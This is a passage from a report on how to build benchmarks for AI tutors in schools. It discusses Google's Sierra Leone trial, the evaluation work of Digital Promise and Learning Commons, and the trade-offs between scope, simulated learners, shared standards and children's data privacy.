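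*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a large effect from Google's own eight-week randomised trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools. Students who used Gemini's Guided Learning mode gained 0.258 standard deviations more in maths than the control group. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

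The trial's results are encouraging for the whole programme, in which teachers designed the lessons and led discussions, but they are weaker evidence of what a benchmark should reward. Gemini asked scaffolding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%, but the trial had no second tutor that behaved differently, so the results don't show whether this approach caused the gains. Students who began with stronger maths skills benefited most, which is a reason to report results by learner as well as by scenario.

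### What institutions are building

In February 2026, Jeremy Roschelle of the education nonprofit Digital Promise said there was no established way to collect education datasets for AI or build benchmarks (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn GSE to support $26 million program, develop educational artificial intelligence*, 2026). Three organisations are now working on different parts of the problem.

Digital Promise (2026) is funding new resources through a $26 million programme and expects to make about 30 grants. The first four went to a benchmark for spotting science misconceptions in students' own words, a way to train simulated students with less human data, leaderboards for speech recognition in education, and KB-TutorBench, a dataset for assessing students' understanding as they learn. The grants last six to 12 months, and all the results will be free to use. Better simulated students would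 help benchmarks cover longer conversations, and better speech recognition would make group work easier to score.

Learning Commons, a nonprofit backed by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, offers "evaluators", which are programs that check AI-generated material against experts' rubrics. Some separately rate the vocabulary, sentence structure and organisation of a text, such as a fourth-grade science passage, and explain the ratings. Others cover feedback on student work, alignment with school standards and skills such as critical thinking. The developers test every evaluator on examples that education experts have already rated.

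These tools suit a company that wants to check thousands of worksheets before students see them. They could score a lesson-material scenario, but judging a passage is much simpler than judging a tutor over ten turns. Learning Commons' undated *Current and planned evaluators* lists student engagement as work for "later".

Google is the only one of the three that has tested whole conversations and measured learning. Its arena also showed why students' opinions can't replace teachers' judgement. Educators who played the students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. However, Edgell and colleagues note that the LearnLM evaluations remain proprietary, so other developers can't simply run them.

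Building a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Edtech Insiders reports that most education technology companies don't try to test their products on benchmarks that researchers publish.

### Where designers disagree

A benchmark covering several scenarios could be one broad suite or several deep ones. A broad suite tests the same models in the same way on everything, which let ELBench compare safety with teaching. But ELBench has far fewer teaching items than L2-Bench, which covers only language teaching. Specialists in language teaching are also more likely to notice a bad language task. A reasonable compromise is for separate teams to build deep modules and agree on a common list of models, settings and ways to report uncertainty. That would keep most of the comparisons without requiring one team to be expert in everything.

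Fixed items are cheap to rerun and make models easy to compare. Live learners are more realistic but expensive, and even Google's arena, which used hundreds of educators and experts to compare five models, had adults play the students. Fixed starting points with simulated students make sense for screening every model. Live pupils are worth the expense for the few models a school might buy, and for checking whether the simulated students can be trusted.

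**Shared standards or local curricula.** Without shared items, a school can't compare results from different countries. But some of what ELBench counts as safe reflects Chinese rules about sensitive topics, and a good history lesson in one country may be off the syllabus in another. *LearnLM* (2024) avoids choosing one definition of good teaching and trains models to follow the one that a teacher or developer specifies. A benchmark that did the same could test whether a model follows a school's approach, but not whether the approach is good.

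It is also unclear who should set a shared standard. Learning Commons has gathered the academic standards of all 50 American states into one dataset, and has more than 70 partners, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Apfel reports in *Learning Commons Launches Open Platform for K-12 Edtech* that critics question whether a private organisation should shape school infrastructure in this way. Labelling every item as shared or local, and scoring the two groups separately, would at least let a school drop the items that don't apply to it. Jiang and colleagues already label their refusal items this way.

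A benchmark covering several scenarios would have to balance open data against pupils' privacy. Open data lets outsiders check the scoring and find faulty items, and small developers can use it without paying for their own. Digital Promise's *What is Infrastructure for AI in K-12 Education?* (2025) argues that datasets, models and benchmarks should be public goods, with high standards for privacy. But the most valuable data are recordings of children. The researchers who studied Ximena's class used microphones and an iPad, and pupils talked about the recording so often that it was one of the seven most common labels in the analysis. A recording with the names removed can still include a story about someone's family, and nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it.

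Designers can publish much of what outsiders need without releasing recordings of children, including the rubrics, the scoring code, the judge's prompts and a set of invented or carefully edited examples. An independent body can keep the recordings and run new models on them, which would also keep the test items hidden. Everyone would have to trust that body, so it should let outside researchers inspect the data under supervision and publish what they find.
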